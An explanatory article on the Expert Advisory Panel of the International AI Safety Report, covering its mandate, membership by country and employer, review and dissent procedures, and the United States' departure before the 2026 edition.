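# The Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report: who sits on it and what it does

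## Where the Panel came from and how its seats are filled

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring review of the science on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Report covers what such systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. It summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. The British government commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, has chaired it from the start.

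About thirty governments and a few international organisations each nominate one person to the Report's Expert Advisory Panel (the Panel), which comments on drafts and advises Bengio on their content. Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior scientific advisers. Nominating Panel members is the only say that governments other than the British one have in who contributes, so the claim that the Report is international in more than its writers' nationalities depends largely on the Panel.

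### What governments agreed to at Bletchley Park

The summit produced two texts on consecutive days. In the better-known one, the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, the attending countries committed to building a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) does not mention a report or a panel.

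The mandate for the Report came a day later in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement the UK government issued as chair of the summit. According to the statement, the countries represented had agreed to back an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK had commissioned Bengio to chair the work, with support from a group of leading academics and advice from an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the countries attending "and other partner countries". The report would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further research, but would not recommend policies. It was to be published before the next summit, and the UK would provide the secretariat.

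This is a weak mandate, because governments agreed to support a report but the statement does not provide for them to approve its text, pay for it or accept its findings. The statement is also the host's account of an agreement, whereas the Declaration is a text that the countries adopted together. The UK government's longer *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) adds that all countries in attendance had welcomed the plan and that digital ministers had committed to working together on it.

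The statement also left open how to choose the Panel's representatives. According to a UK government policy paper, participants in one of the summit's discussions said that countries should nominate them.

### The Chair, the writers and the staff

On 1 February 2024 the UK announced the Panel and published rules for the whole project. The government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, as one inspiration for the rules. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures* (UK government, 2024) contains the rules, which divide the work among five parties.

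Bengio is the Chair. He has ultimate responsibility for the Report and makes the final decisions on its scope, writers and wording. He appoints the researchers in the Writing Group, who draft the Report. The February 2026 edition had 33 of them, including two lead writers, three chapter leads and four "core writers". He also appoints the Senior Advisers, researchers who give the writers direction and advice. There were 24 for that edition.

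The Secretariat is the administrative staff, which helps recruit the writers, convenes the Panel and collates its comments. The staff come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The Panel is the fifth party, and its formal task is to advise the Chair on content.

The UK government wrote in the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the Secretariat's staff until they settled on a long-term international home. A year later the British institute was still one of the Secretariat's two hosts. The UK commissioned the Report, employs much of the staff who assemble the Panel, and nominates one of the Panel's members, while other governments have at most the last of these roles.

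### The editions

The UK originally planned one report in two instalments, due in the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The interim edition came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out a few weeks late, on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The report was called the "State of the Science" report in the Bletchley statement. It was renamed the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in February 2024, then the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI for the interim edition. It took its present title with the first full edition.

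Two shorter "Key Updates" followed in autumn 2025. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October and covered new capabilities and what they imply for several risks. According to its foreword, Key Updates are needed because the field moves too fast for a yearly publication to keep up. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), appeared in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition came out shortly before the summit in India, on 3 February 2026, the date on PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

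### Who gets a seat and who picks the person

The Panel has "31 nominated representatives from each nation present at the Bletchley Summit", plus one person nominated by the UN. This evidently means 32 people in all, with one from each of the 31 nations, although the wording literally says 31 per nation. Each nation chooses its own representative.

A government has a seat because of its connection to one summit in 2023, and it alone chooses who fills the seat. The Secretariat leads the formation of the Panel by "working closely with the appropriate nations", but the rules give neither it nor the Chair the power to reject a nominee. The Chair's final authority covers the Writing Group, the scope and the text, but not the Panel's membership.

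In practice, governments keep their seats when their members change. Kenya filled its seat in the interim edition with someone marked as an interim member. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on Panel members, updated on 4 July 2025, kept rows for Australia and the Philippines, each marked "awaiting nomination". It therefore listed 33 seats and 31 people.

The published rules set no test of expertise or independence for Panel nominees. The UK government's text does set criteria for the other groups. The Chair must choose writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise", and must choose both writers and Senior Advisers in line with the document's objectives and principles, which include objectivity, impartiality and a breadth of expert views. The closest equivalent for the Panel is a general principle that reports should be transparent about the interests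 of those contributing. That principle might oblige a nominee to disclose a conflict of interest, but it would not bar anyone from the Panel for having one. Governments may nominate university scientists, serving officials or company executives, and they have nominated all three.

There is a decent argument for leaving it that way. The Panel is meant to give each government a nominee it trusts, and few governments would accept a British-run office vetting their choice. Expertise matters most in the drafting, and the rules do call for it there. But the word "expert" in the Panel's name then describes the people governments are expected to send, and nobody checks that they have sent them. The Report's contributor counts have the same weakness. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, presented the first full edition as the work of 96 AI experts, 33 of whom were the Panel. The rules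 did not require those 33 to demonstrate expertise, though many of them would meet any reasonable standard.

Under the rules, the Panel's composition also "should be reevaluated after each AI Safety Summit". The rules do not specify who carries out the re-evaluation, by what standard, or whether it concerns the people or the list of countries. It also depends on a series of summits that has little formal organisation. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a briefing Bengio co-authored, described the summits as still reliant on informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. It also found that participation had widened at Paris and Delhi, but between May 2024 and February 2026 the Panel gained one international organisation and no new country.

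It is not clear that these rules still apply. The sections on organisation and procedure cover only the interim edition and the first full one, and the document provides for a review and update before any later report. The UK government revised its web page on the Panel, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), in July 2025, when the second edition was already in preparation. The page still relied on the rules of February 2024, and the only change it logged was to the list of members. The safest reading is that the nomination procedure continued by custom.

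### Counting the seats

Official descriptions of the Panel's size differ from one another, mostly because the Panel itself changed, and partly because of loose wording. These are the figures for each edition:

| Edition | Date | Countries | Organisations | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
| First full Report | January 2025 | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33 |
| Two Key Updates | October and November 2025 | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33 |
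| Second full Report | February 2026 | 29 | EU, UN, OECD | 32 |

The Panel's initial 32 seats fit the rules if the EU counts as a "nation", since 30 countries, the EU and the UN make 32. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists 32 Panel members among its contributors. By January 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that works extensively on AI policy, also had a seat, although the published rules don't provide for one. This brought the total to 33. The total was still 33 in both Key Updates.

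The United States is missing from the Panel in the second full edition, which brings the total back to 32 seats. The interim edition also had 32, but its Panel included the United States and not the OECD.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states in its abstract that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative, which makes 32 Panel members. The report's list of 92 authors confirms this total, since 32 names remain after subtracting the Chair, 33 writers, 24 Senior Advisers and two people who advised the Chair during the planning phase.

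In the body of the same edition, however, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write of nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". That is correct if "over 30" counts both, since 29 countries and three organisations make 32. But the phrase can also naturally be read as over 30 countries plus some organisations, which is wrong. Shortening it to "over 30 countries" would be wrong for any edition, because the Panel had 30 countries at its largest.

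### Mexico and New Zealand

The 30 countries with a nominee on the Panel in May 2024 were the 28 on the Bletchley Declaration's original list of signatories, plus Mexico and New Zealand. That list also includes the EU.

Mexico is absent from the Declaration's list but appears on the list attached to the UK government's statement of 2 November, so the UK counted it among the countries that agreed to support the Report. New Zealand is on neither list. It joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024, months after taking its Panel seat. That seat is hard to reconcile with the rule that seats belong to nations "present" at Bletchley Park. It is consistent with the original statement, which included "other partner countries", and with the UK's later notices, in which the Panel's countries are those "invited" to the summit.

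The British science secretary added to this confusion in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee on 29 January 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote that the Report delivered on the mandate of "the 30 nations present" at the summit. The list of 2 November does have thirty entries, but one of them is the EU. The Panel's thirty countries differ from that list because they include New Zealand and not the EU, which has its own seat on the Panel.

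The number 29 also refers to three different groups of countries. The statement of 2 November lists 29 countries, including Mexico but not New Zealand. The Declaration has covered 29 since October 2024, including New Zealand but not Mexico. The Panel of February 2026 has 29, including both but not the United States.

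## The members and the institutions they come from

Four lists of the Panel's members name a total of 42 people for 33 seats. The interim edition of May 2024 lists 32 members and their employers, and the first full edition of January 2025 does the same for 33. The UK government's notice of July 2025 also gives job titles.

The February 2026 edition gives less detail. It lists the countries and organisations that nominated members, but refers readers to the Report's website for the members' names. The 32 members do appear in the edition's author list, but the list doesn't show which country or organisation each one represents or where they work.

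Of the 32 members, 28 were on the July 2025 list and presumably kept their seats. The other four members are Liming Zhu, Aoife McLysaght, Leandro Angelo Aguirre and Jonathan Collas, and the four remaining seats are for Australia, Ireland, the Philippines and France.

Only Zhu's seat is directly confirmed. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) names him as Australia's representative for the November 2025 Key Update, and the department's page on the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues names him again. He is a research director at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

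McLysaght is a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin and Ireland's Government Science Advisor, according to the Irish government's *Minister O’Donovan welcomes the appointment of Government Science Advisor*. Aguirre is a deputy commissioner of the Philippines' National Privacy Commission. Neither source mentions the Panel, but the names match and both countries have open seats, so there is little doubt that these are the Panel members. The remaining seat, France's, would then be Collas's, though only elimination supports this.

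### Seats, holders and turnover

The table counts Türkiye under the Middle East and Mexico under Latin America. Semicolons separate successive holders.

| Region | Same holder on every list | Seats that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | China (Yi Zeng), India (Balaraman Ravindran), Indonesia (Hammam Riza), Japan (Hiroaki Kitano), New Zealand (Gill Jolly), Republic of Korea (Kyoung Mu Lee), Singapore (Denise Wong) | Australia (Bronwyn Fox; vacant; Liming Zhu), Philippines (Dominic Ligot; vacant; Leandro Angelo Aguirre) |
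| Europe | Germany (Antonio Krüger), Italy (Andrea Monti), Netherlands (Haroon Sheikh), Spain (Nuria Oliver), Switzerland (Christian Busch), Ukraine (Oleksii Molchanovskyi) | France (Guillaume Avrin; Jonathan Collas), Ireland (Ciarán Seoighe; Aoife McLysaght), UK (Angela McLean; Chris Johnson) |
| Middle East | Israel (Ziv Katzir), Saudi Arabia (Fahad Albalawi), Türkiye (Ahmet Halit Hatip) | UAE (Marwan Alserkal; Noora AlMalek) |
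| North America | Canada (Mona Nemer) | US (Saif Khan; Abby Warren; no seat in 2026) |
| Africa | Nigeria (Olubunmi Ajala), Rwanda (Crystal Rugege) | Kenya (Mary Kerema; Nusu Mwamanzi; Mary Kerema) |
| Latin America | Brazil (André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho), Chile (Raquel Pezoa), Mexico (José Ramón López Portillo) | None |
| International organisations | EU (Juha Heikkilä), UN (Amandeep Gill) | OECD (Jerry Sheehan; Audrey Plonk) |

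Of the 30 countries on the panel in January 2025, nine were in Europe and nine in the Asia-Pacific region. Africa and Latin America had three each, and three nominees can hardly represent all 54 African countries. Russia, South Africa and Argentina have never had a seat. The spread mostly reflects which countries the British government invited to Bletchley Park in 2023.

Membership has been fairly stable. Only Kenya and the UK changed their members between May 2024 and January 2025. Of the 33 seats in January 2025, 25 appear to have had the same holder in February 2026, seven had a new one, and the US seat no longer existed. Twenty-four people are on all four lists, so most of the Panel that advised on the 2026 edition had served since the project began.

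When governments changed their nominee, they often chose someone from the same institution. Both US members worked at the Commerce Department, and both Kenyan members at the ministry for information technology. At the OECD, Plonk was deputy director of the directorate that Sheehan had led. The change was larger in the Philippines, where Ligot came from a company, CirroLytix, and Aguirre is a lawyer at a regulator. Aguirre has held his post since February 2018 and earlier advised on the bill that became the country's Data Privacy Act of 2012, according to *Leandro Angelo Y. Aguirre*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

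The Australian and Philippine seats were vacant in July 2025, at the end of a planning phase for the second edition that had begun in February. If the seats had been empty for long, the two governments had nobody on the Panel for at least some of the planning. During the preparation of that edition, Bengio narrowed the Report's scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Australia had a member again for the November Key Update. The February 2026 author list is the first of the four to show a new member for the Philippines.

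The July 2025 notice also appears to contain a copying error. It lists Kyoung Mu Lee, South Korea's member, as technical adviser to the "Honourable Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", which is word for word the post of Olubunmi Ajala, Nigeria's member, three rows above. The two earlier lists place Lee in the department of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University. The error matters only if someone uses the notice to count government officials, because Lee would be wrongly included.

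The February 2026 author list appears to be the latest dated record of the membership. The UK government has withdrawn its web page for the 2025 report by Bengio and colleagues and now directs readers to the Report's own site for updates and future editions. Any later membership changes would most likely appear on that site first.

### Officials, academics and companies

The January 2025 list is the best one for comparing employers because it has no vacancies and gives an affiliation or office for every member. The tally below counts each member once, under the affiliation or office printed beside their name. Public bodies that mainly do research or teaching count as research institutes, even if the state funds or owns them. Bodies that exist to advise a government are grouped with that government.

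| Type of employer | Members | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| National ministry, agency or official advisory body | 17 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, UAE, UK, US |
| University or research institute | 10 | Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Republic of Korea, Rwanda, Spain |
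| Company | 3 | Japan, Mexico, Philippines |
| International organisation | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |

A few of these classifications are judgement calls. Haroon Sheikh belongs to the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy, and Oleksii Molchanovskyi to an expert committee on AI development in Ukraine. Moving both to the research group would reduce the number of national officials and advisers to 15, half of the country seats. Moving Crystal Rugege of Rwanda out of the research group would instead raise it to 18. Andrea Monti changed groups while keeping his seat. The interim edition listed him at the University of Chieti-Pescara, and the next edition listed him as a legal expert for an undersecretary in the Italian prime minister's office.

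By any reasonable count, people who work for or formally advise governments and international organisations make up at least half of the Panel. Most of the Senior Advisers, by contrast, work at universities.

The officials vary in role and rank. Mona Nemer's job as Canada's Chief Science Advisor includes explaining research to ministers, although her own field is the molecular biology of the heart. New Zealand, the UK and now Ireland have also sent science advisers. Denise Wong is an assistant chief executive at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which promotes and regulates the digital industry. She runs the authority's data innovation and protection group. Ajala advises a minister directly. The July 2025 notice includes a UN under-secretary-general and an associate project manager from the UAE government's AI office.

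People in these posts can tell Bengio whether a draft makes sense to the governments meant to use it, but they may not be the best people to catch mistakes about how developers train models.

Several panel members come from universities and research institutes. Balaraman Ravindran is a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras who researches machine learning. Nuria Oliver directs ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish institute in a European network of AI laboratories. Antonio Krüger heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Raquel Pezoa, an academic at Chile's Federico Santa María Technical University, has been on the panel throughout. Rugege fits this group less clearly because the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which she manages in Rwanda, works more on technology policy than on laboratory research.

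Hiroaki Kitano of Japan, Sony Group's chief technology officer, is the most prominent of the three company members. The July 2025 notice also lists him as executive deputy president. *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* (Landi, 2024), a news story on the Panel's launch, opened with "industry experts" and named Sony's technology chief and the UN's technology envoy as examples. This is misleading, since the envoy is a UN official and only three of the 33 members in January 2025 worked for companies.

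Most companies that commented on that edition did so as industry reviewers rather than through the Panel. The acknowledgements list 14 of these reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but not Sony. Kitano, a Sony executive, has the standing of a national nominee, which the industry reviewers lack, and Sony has a commercial interest in AI. But Sony is not among the leading developers of the general-purpose models that the Report mainly examines, and no government has put an employee of one of those developers on the Panel.

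### The UN, the EU and the OECD

Amandeep Gill, the UN's member, is the Secretary-General's envoy on technology and an under-secretary-general. The UN now has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is easy to confuse with this one. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 40 members from all five UN regions, with Bengio himself and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, as co-chairs.

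Bengio wrote in his foreword that the second edition has a narrower focus partly so that the Report complements other efforts, including the UN's panel. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which are outside the 2026 edition's scope. Having the same person lead both projects should make it easier to avoid duplication, but it also makes the UN's panel a weaker independent check on the Report than its separate membership suggests.

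Juha Heikkilä has held the EU's seat from the start. He is an adviser on AI at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. He brings the view of a regulator with binding powers, which few other members can offer. Six EU countries (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) also have their own seats, so people working under EU law fill seven in total.

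Even so, the Report does not use the EU's definition of "systemic risk". In the AI Act, the term means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The Report's 2026 glossary uses it for risks that come from how AI changes behaviour, organisations or society, and includes a note on the difference. A lawyer in Brussels and a reader of the Report could easily misunderstand each other, but the note shows that the writers were aware of the EU's definition when they kept their own.

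The OECD's first member was Jerry Sheehan, director of its science, technology and innovation directorate. Audrey Plonk had replaced him by July 2025. The organisation adopted a set of AI principles in 2019 and collects evidence on AI policy across countries. In his 2026 foreword, Bengio credits new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies predictions, for the edition's more specific scenarios and forecasts. The OECD thus supplied some of the evidence and also had a nominee commenting on the draft, so Plonk was not an outside reader of those scenarios, though such overlap is common in scientific assessments.

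### Yi Zeng and China's part in the Report

China has had the same member, Yi Zeng, on all four lists. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body in Beijing, where he works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. He was also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and served on the AI advisory body that the UN Secretary-General set up in 2023. For the February 2026 edition, the Panel still had a Chinese nominee but no longer had an American one.

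Zeng had publicly raised concerns about AI before the Panel existed. In May 2023, he and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July, Zeng briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI. He argued that current systems process information without real understanding, so people should not trust them to make decisions. He also warned that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, partly because nobody has found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses.

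China's nominee and the Chair have similar views on whether severe risks deserve attention, so the nominee's support for the Report's general approach is weak evidence that it would persuade a Chinese sceptic.

The Chinese government does not appear to have publicly explained its choice of Zeng, and the lists give only the country, not the ministry or office that nominated him. His expertise and UN work could explain the choice, as could a wish to send someone foreign researchers already knew, but both explanations are guesses.

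It is also doubtful that he speaks for the government. He works for a state institution and the government nominated him to the panel, so his ties to it are closer than an ordinary academic reviewer's. But he appeared at the Security Council as an invited expert, and China's ambassador delivered the country's position separately. The membership lists show no mandate for him to state official policy. It is safer to conclude that Beijing accepts him as its nominee but does not necessarily share his views on extinction.

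Other people from Chinese institutions contribute without being nominated by the Chinese government. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, have been Senior Advisers for the interim edition and both full ones. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, has been a writer on all three. The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai is listed as an industry reviewer for the January 2025 edition but not for the 2026 one. The Chair could keep Yao, Zhang and Ng even if China gave up its seat on the Panel, just as American researchers continued to write for the 2026 edition without a US nominee.

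## How the Panel reviews drafts and how disagreements are settled

Panel members advise on an edition's scope, comment on drafts and see a near-final version before publication. They cannot vote on the text or block it. The UK government's rules of February 2024 are still the most detailed public account of the procedure, though they may not apply to later editions.

### From scope to publication

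The Panel's work starts before there is a draft. In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio thanked the members for helping to shape its scope and later commenting on the full draft. That edition covered only general-purpose AI at least as capable as the leading models of the day. It left out military uses and "narrow" AI, meaning systems trained for one task or a few similar ones. Bengio does not specify in the foreword which of these choices the Panel influenced.

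The rules require at least two Panel meetings for each report. Bengio chairs them, and members give feedback on draft content. The interim edition came out less than four months after the Panel launched.

The Secretariat then collates the comments and coordinates the edits. This job carries influence because when thirty-odd people comment on a long technical document, some of them will contradict each other, and somebody has to turn their comments into instructions a writer can follow. The rules do not require anyone to publish the comments, the minutes or the writers' replies. The procedure is public, in line with the project's principle that its process should be "open and publicly known", but a reader generally can't tell which sentences a nominee's comment changed.

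The last draft that members receive is near-final, but the text can still change afterwards. Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. The version the UK government published in January 2025 opens with a note on two later developments: test results for OpenAI's o3 model and the release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the note, which he labelled as the Chair's own, Bengio advises readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the authors wrote the risk assessments. The rules did not require him to take the note back to the Panel.

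### What the Chair decides

Bengio has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. The rules do not require him to follow the Panel's advice, or the Secretariat's advice on whom to appoint.

The project's principles partly limit Bengio's freedom. They require reports to stay neutral on policy, acknowledge the limitations of the evidence, and show where experts agree and disagree. A Panel member who can point to a breach of these principles has a better argument than one who would simply have written the passage differently, though Bengio would still judge the claim.

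Bengio and colleagues describe the arrangement a little differently in the 2026 edition, where the writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content" under the Chair's leadership. Both descriptions can be true if Bengio delegates most decisions, and individual writers do seem to have a lot of responsibility for their own sections. CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), a podcast from a Washington think tank, credits the section on technical safeguards to Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT. A nominee who objected to something in that section would presumably have to persuade Casper first, and Bengio only if that failed.

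Bengio chose not to take input from private-sector representatives for the interim edition, to avoid conflicts of interest. But the Panel for that edition included three members from companies, whom he had no power to turn away, so the exclusion was less complete than his note suggests.

### The dispute rule

Bengio and the Secretariat first try to bring Panel members to a consensus on the content. If members still disagree after their meetings, Bengio decides. Anyone who disagrees with the near-final version may then have their view noted in a footnote or appendix to the published Report.

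The rules don't define consensus or provide for a vote, so one member can prevent a consensus but can't hold up publication. Bengio may overrule nominees no matter how many object. Under the procedure, members can insist only on having their objections noted, but this gives the Panel some leverage because he would hardly want to print twenty of them.

A differing view is an objection to the Report itself. Disagreements among researchers about AI belong in the main text, which is supposed to present them objectively. The interim edition, for example, reported that some experts expected AI capabilities to advance slowly, while others expected rapid or extremely rapid progress. A nominee with a minority opinion on that question could find it already in the text and have no reason to dissent.

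### Ireland's objections to the interim edition

The interim edition has a page headed "Differing views" just before the glossary. Its two entries are both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who then worked at the research funder Science Foundation Ireland. They briefly summarize his views in reported speech ("Noted concern that ..."), and the page includes no reply from Bengio.

In the first, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but worried that its language could still leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report. Bengio had written in his own note, two pages earlier, that a balanced discussion was especially important to him. The two men evidently disagreed about whether the draft was balanced, and more evidence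 about AI would not have settled the disagreement.

The second entry lists requests for future editions. Seoighe wanted them to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to cover regulatory as well as technical ways of reducing the risks. He also asked for coverage of human rights assessments, whose absence he called a significant omission. These assessments examine a system's likely effects on people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it.

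The first full edition partly addressed the complaint about tone. Its introductory pages state that AI helps people and organisations be more effective most of the time, a reassurance missing from the equivalent passage in the interim edition. But one paragraph in those pages also warns twice that "the stakes are high", a phrase the interim edition's version used once.

Seoighe's other requests fared worse, at least judging by how the edition is organised:

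- **Information and democracy.** The 2025 edition has a section on the manipulation of public opinion, but the interim edition already had one.
- **Education.** It has no section of its own.
- **Regulation.** A new section covers societal challenges for risk management and policymaking. The ban on policy recommendations would not have prevented a fuller survey, since describing several regulatory approaches is not the same as recommending one.
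- **Human rights assessments.** They have no section either, so any discussion of them would have to sit within a broader one, such as the section on identifying and assessing risks.

In his foreword, Bengio says the main changes since the interim edition are greater scientific rigour, new topics such as open-weight models (which anyone can download), and a structure better suited to policymakers. He does not link any of them to Seoighe's objections.

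The second Key Update later covered governance frameworks from governments and international organisations, which is closer to what Seoighe had wanted on regulation. The 2026 edition moved further from his request on human rights, which it placed among the broader concerns that it leaves to other assessments.

Seoighe stayed on the Panel for the 2025 edition and spoke about it publicly before Aoife McLysaght took over Ireland's seat. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* quotes him as saying that "Russel" (evidently Stuart Russell, a Senior Adviser) compared today's AI to the Wright brothers' first aircraft. On this view, there is still time to set rules without stifling innovation, which is close to the message Seoighe thought the interim edition had made too weakly.

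### Why the lack of later dissents proves little

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a "Differing views" section in its contents. After the conclusion, the 2025 edition has only a list of acronyms, a glossary, a citation guide and the references, and the 2026 edition has the same without the acronyms, so neither has a separate appendix of dissents. The rules also allow dissents in footnotes, which a contents list would not show, although that would be odd after the interim edition gave Seoighe's dissent its own page.

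Even if the report printed no differing views, that would be weak evidence that members agreed. The contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", yet that edition had no section of dissents. Some members may have got the changes they wanted at the draft stage. Others may have thought their objections too small to print, or may not have read the draft closely enough to have any.

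Officials have another reason not to dissent, which is that their objections may be published under their names. The interim edition printed Seoighe's name and country above each dissenting entry, and a ministry employee would probably need clearance for that. A government with a serious objection can also decline to back the report, as the United States did with the 2026 edition.

Readers can infer at most that no member insisted on an appendix entry. This does not mean that all 32 Panel members endorsed the text.

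### Review of the 2026 edition and the Key Updates

The second full edition went through two rounds of review. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then the Panel, the Senior Advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society reviewed a consolidated draft. The writers and the Chair considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate".

By the time the Panel sees the draft, specialists should already have caught many of the technical errors. The chapters have also been consolidated, so members can judge balance and tone, which they can't do from separate chapters. But writers are less willing to rethink a chapter at that point.

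The Panel's comments also compete with many more than they did in 2024:

| Edition | The Panel's part, as the edition describes it | Outside reviewers named |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Helped shape the scope, then commented on the full draft | 5 British organisations |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Thanked as contributors, with no specific task described | 19 civil society groups, 14 companies |
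| First Key Update, October 2025 | Advises the Chair; "technical feedback only" | 5 researchers |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Advises the Chair; "technical feedback only" | 3 researchers |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Advises the Chair; "technical feedback only" | 30 civil society groups, 18 companies, 71 informal reviewers |

The companies reviewing the 2026 edition included OpenAI, which was not on the January 2025 list. Under the 2024 rules, the Panel could demand a printed dissent, but these outside reviewers could not.

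Panel members probably still had the right to have dissenting views noted in the 2026 edition, but this is less certain. The edition's account of its review mentions neither consensus nor differing views, though in July 2025 the UK government page on the Panel still mentioned that the Report could note dissenting views.

The Panel's role in choosing the 2026 edition's scope is also unclear. Bengio wrote that he had narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation", but did not say whom he consulted. He probably consulted the Panel, given its role in 2024.

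Even less is public about how the Panel worked on the Key Updates. The 2024 rules predate them, so it is unclear whether the minimum of two meetings applied. The Panel seems unlikely to have met twice for each update, since they came out in consecutive months. The updates' lists of outside reviewers may also be incomplete. The second update lists three individual researchers, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources names four Australian organisations that contributed to it.

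### "Technical feedback only"

The contributor list in the January 2025 edition names the Panel's members and the bodies that nominated them, and states no limit on their role. In July 2025, a UK government notice still described members as advising the Chair and promoting the findings in their own countries.

The restriction to technical feedback seems to have first appeared in October 2025. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that the Panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Report nor the Panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 edition use the same wording.

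None of the three publications explains the addition. Its most likely purpose is to avoid the impression that nominees, especially serving officials, have committed their governments to a policy. It describes the Panel's work too narrowly, because helping to set the scope goes beyond technical feedback, as did Seoighe's complaint about tone. The sentence before it still describes the Panel as advising the Chair "on the content of the Report", the same broad task as in the 2024 rules, so the addition is better read as a disclaimer of endorsement than as a new limit on what members may raise.

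Another disclaimer became slightly weaker at about the same time. Up to and including the first Key Update, the standard wording was that the Report "does not represent" the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the supporting governments. From the second, this became "does not necessarily represent". The new wording is more accurate, since the Chair presumably agrees with much of a text he controls.

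Bengio's office was less careful in its February 2026 press release, carried by PR Newswire, which twice described the Report as "backed by" the Panel. A casual reader would take that to mean that the nominees endorsed the findings, but the edition itself does not claim that they did. Its author list creates a similar impression by including Panel members, whereas the 2024 rules gave shared credit only to the writers and Senior Advisers.

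### Since February 2026

No new edition or Key Update appears to have come out between February and early December 2026, whereas both 2025 Key Updates were out by the end of November. There also seem to be no revised rules and no published timetable for a third edition, so it is unclear what, if anything, the Panel is working on.

The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN report covers subjects including education, human rights, democracy and the governance of AI, which are largely the topics Seoighe had asked the Report to cover two years earlier. A nominee who now wants them in the Report will have to explain why the UN panel's coverage is not enough.

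## What a nomination commits a government to, and how independent the Report is

The United States kept its seat on the Panel after a change of president but later gave it up. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department held the seat under Joe Biden. By July 2025, under Donald Trump, the UK government was listing Abby Warren, a Commerce lawyer responsible for AI and technology, in his place. Both Key Updates that autumn still counted 30 countries, though neither named them. The February 2026 edition lists no US nominee.

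Bengio appears to have given the only public account of what happened. When the edition came out, he told a reporter that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The US feedback is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether officials objected to a passage, to the whole exercise, or just to having the country's name on it.

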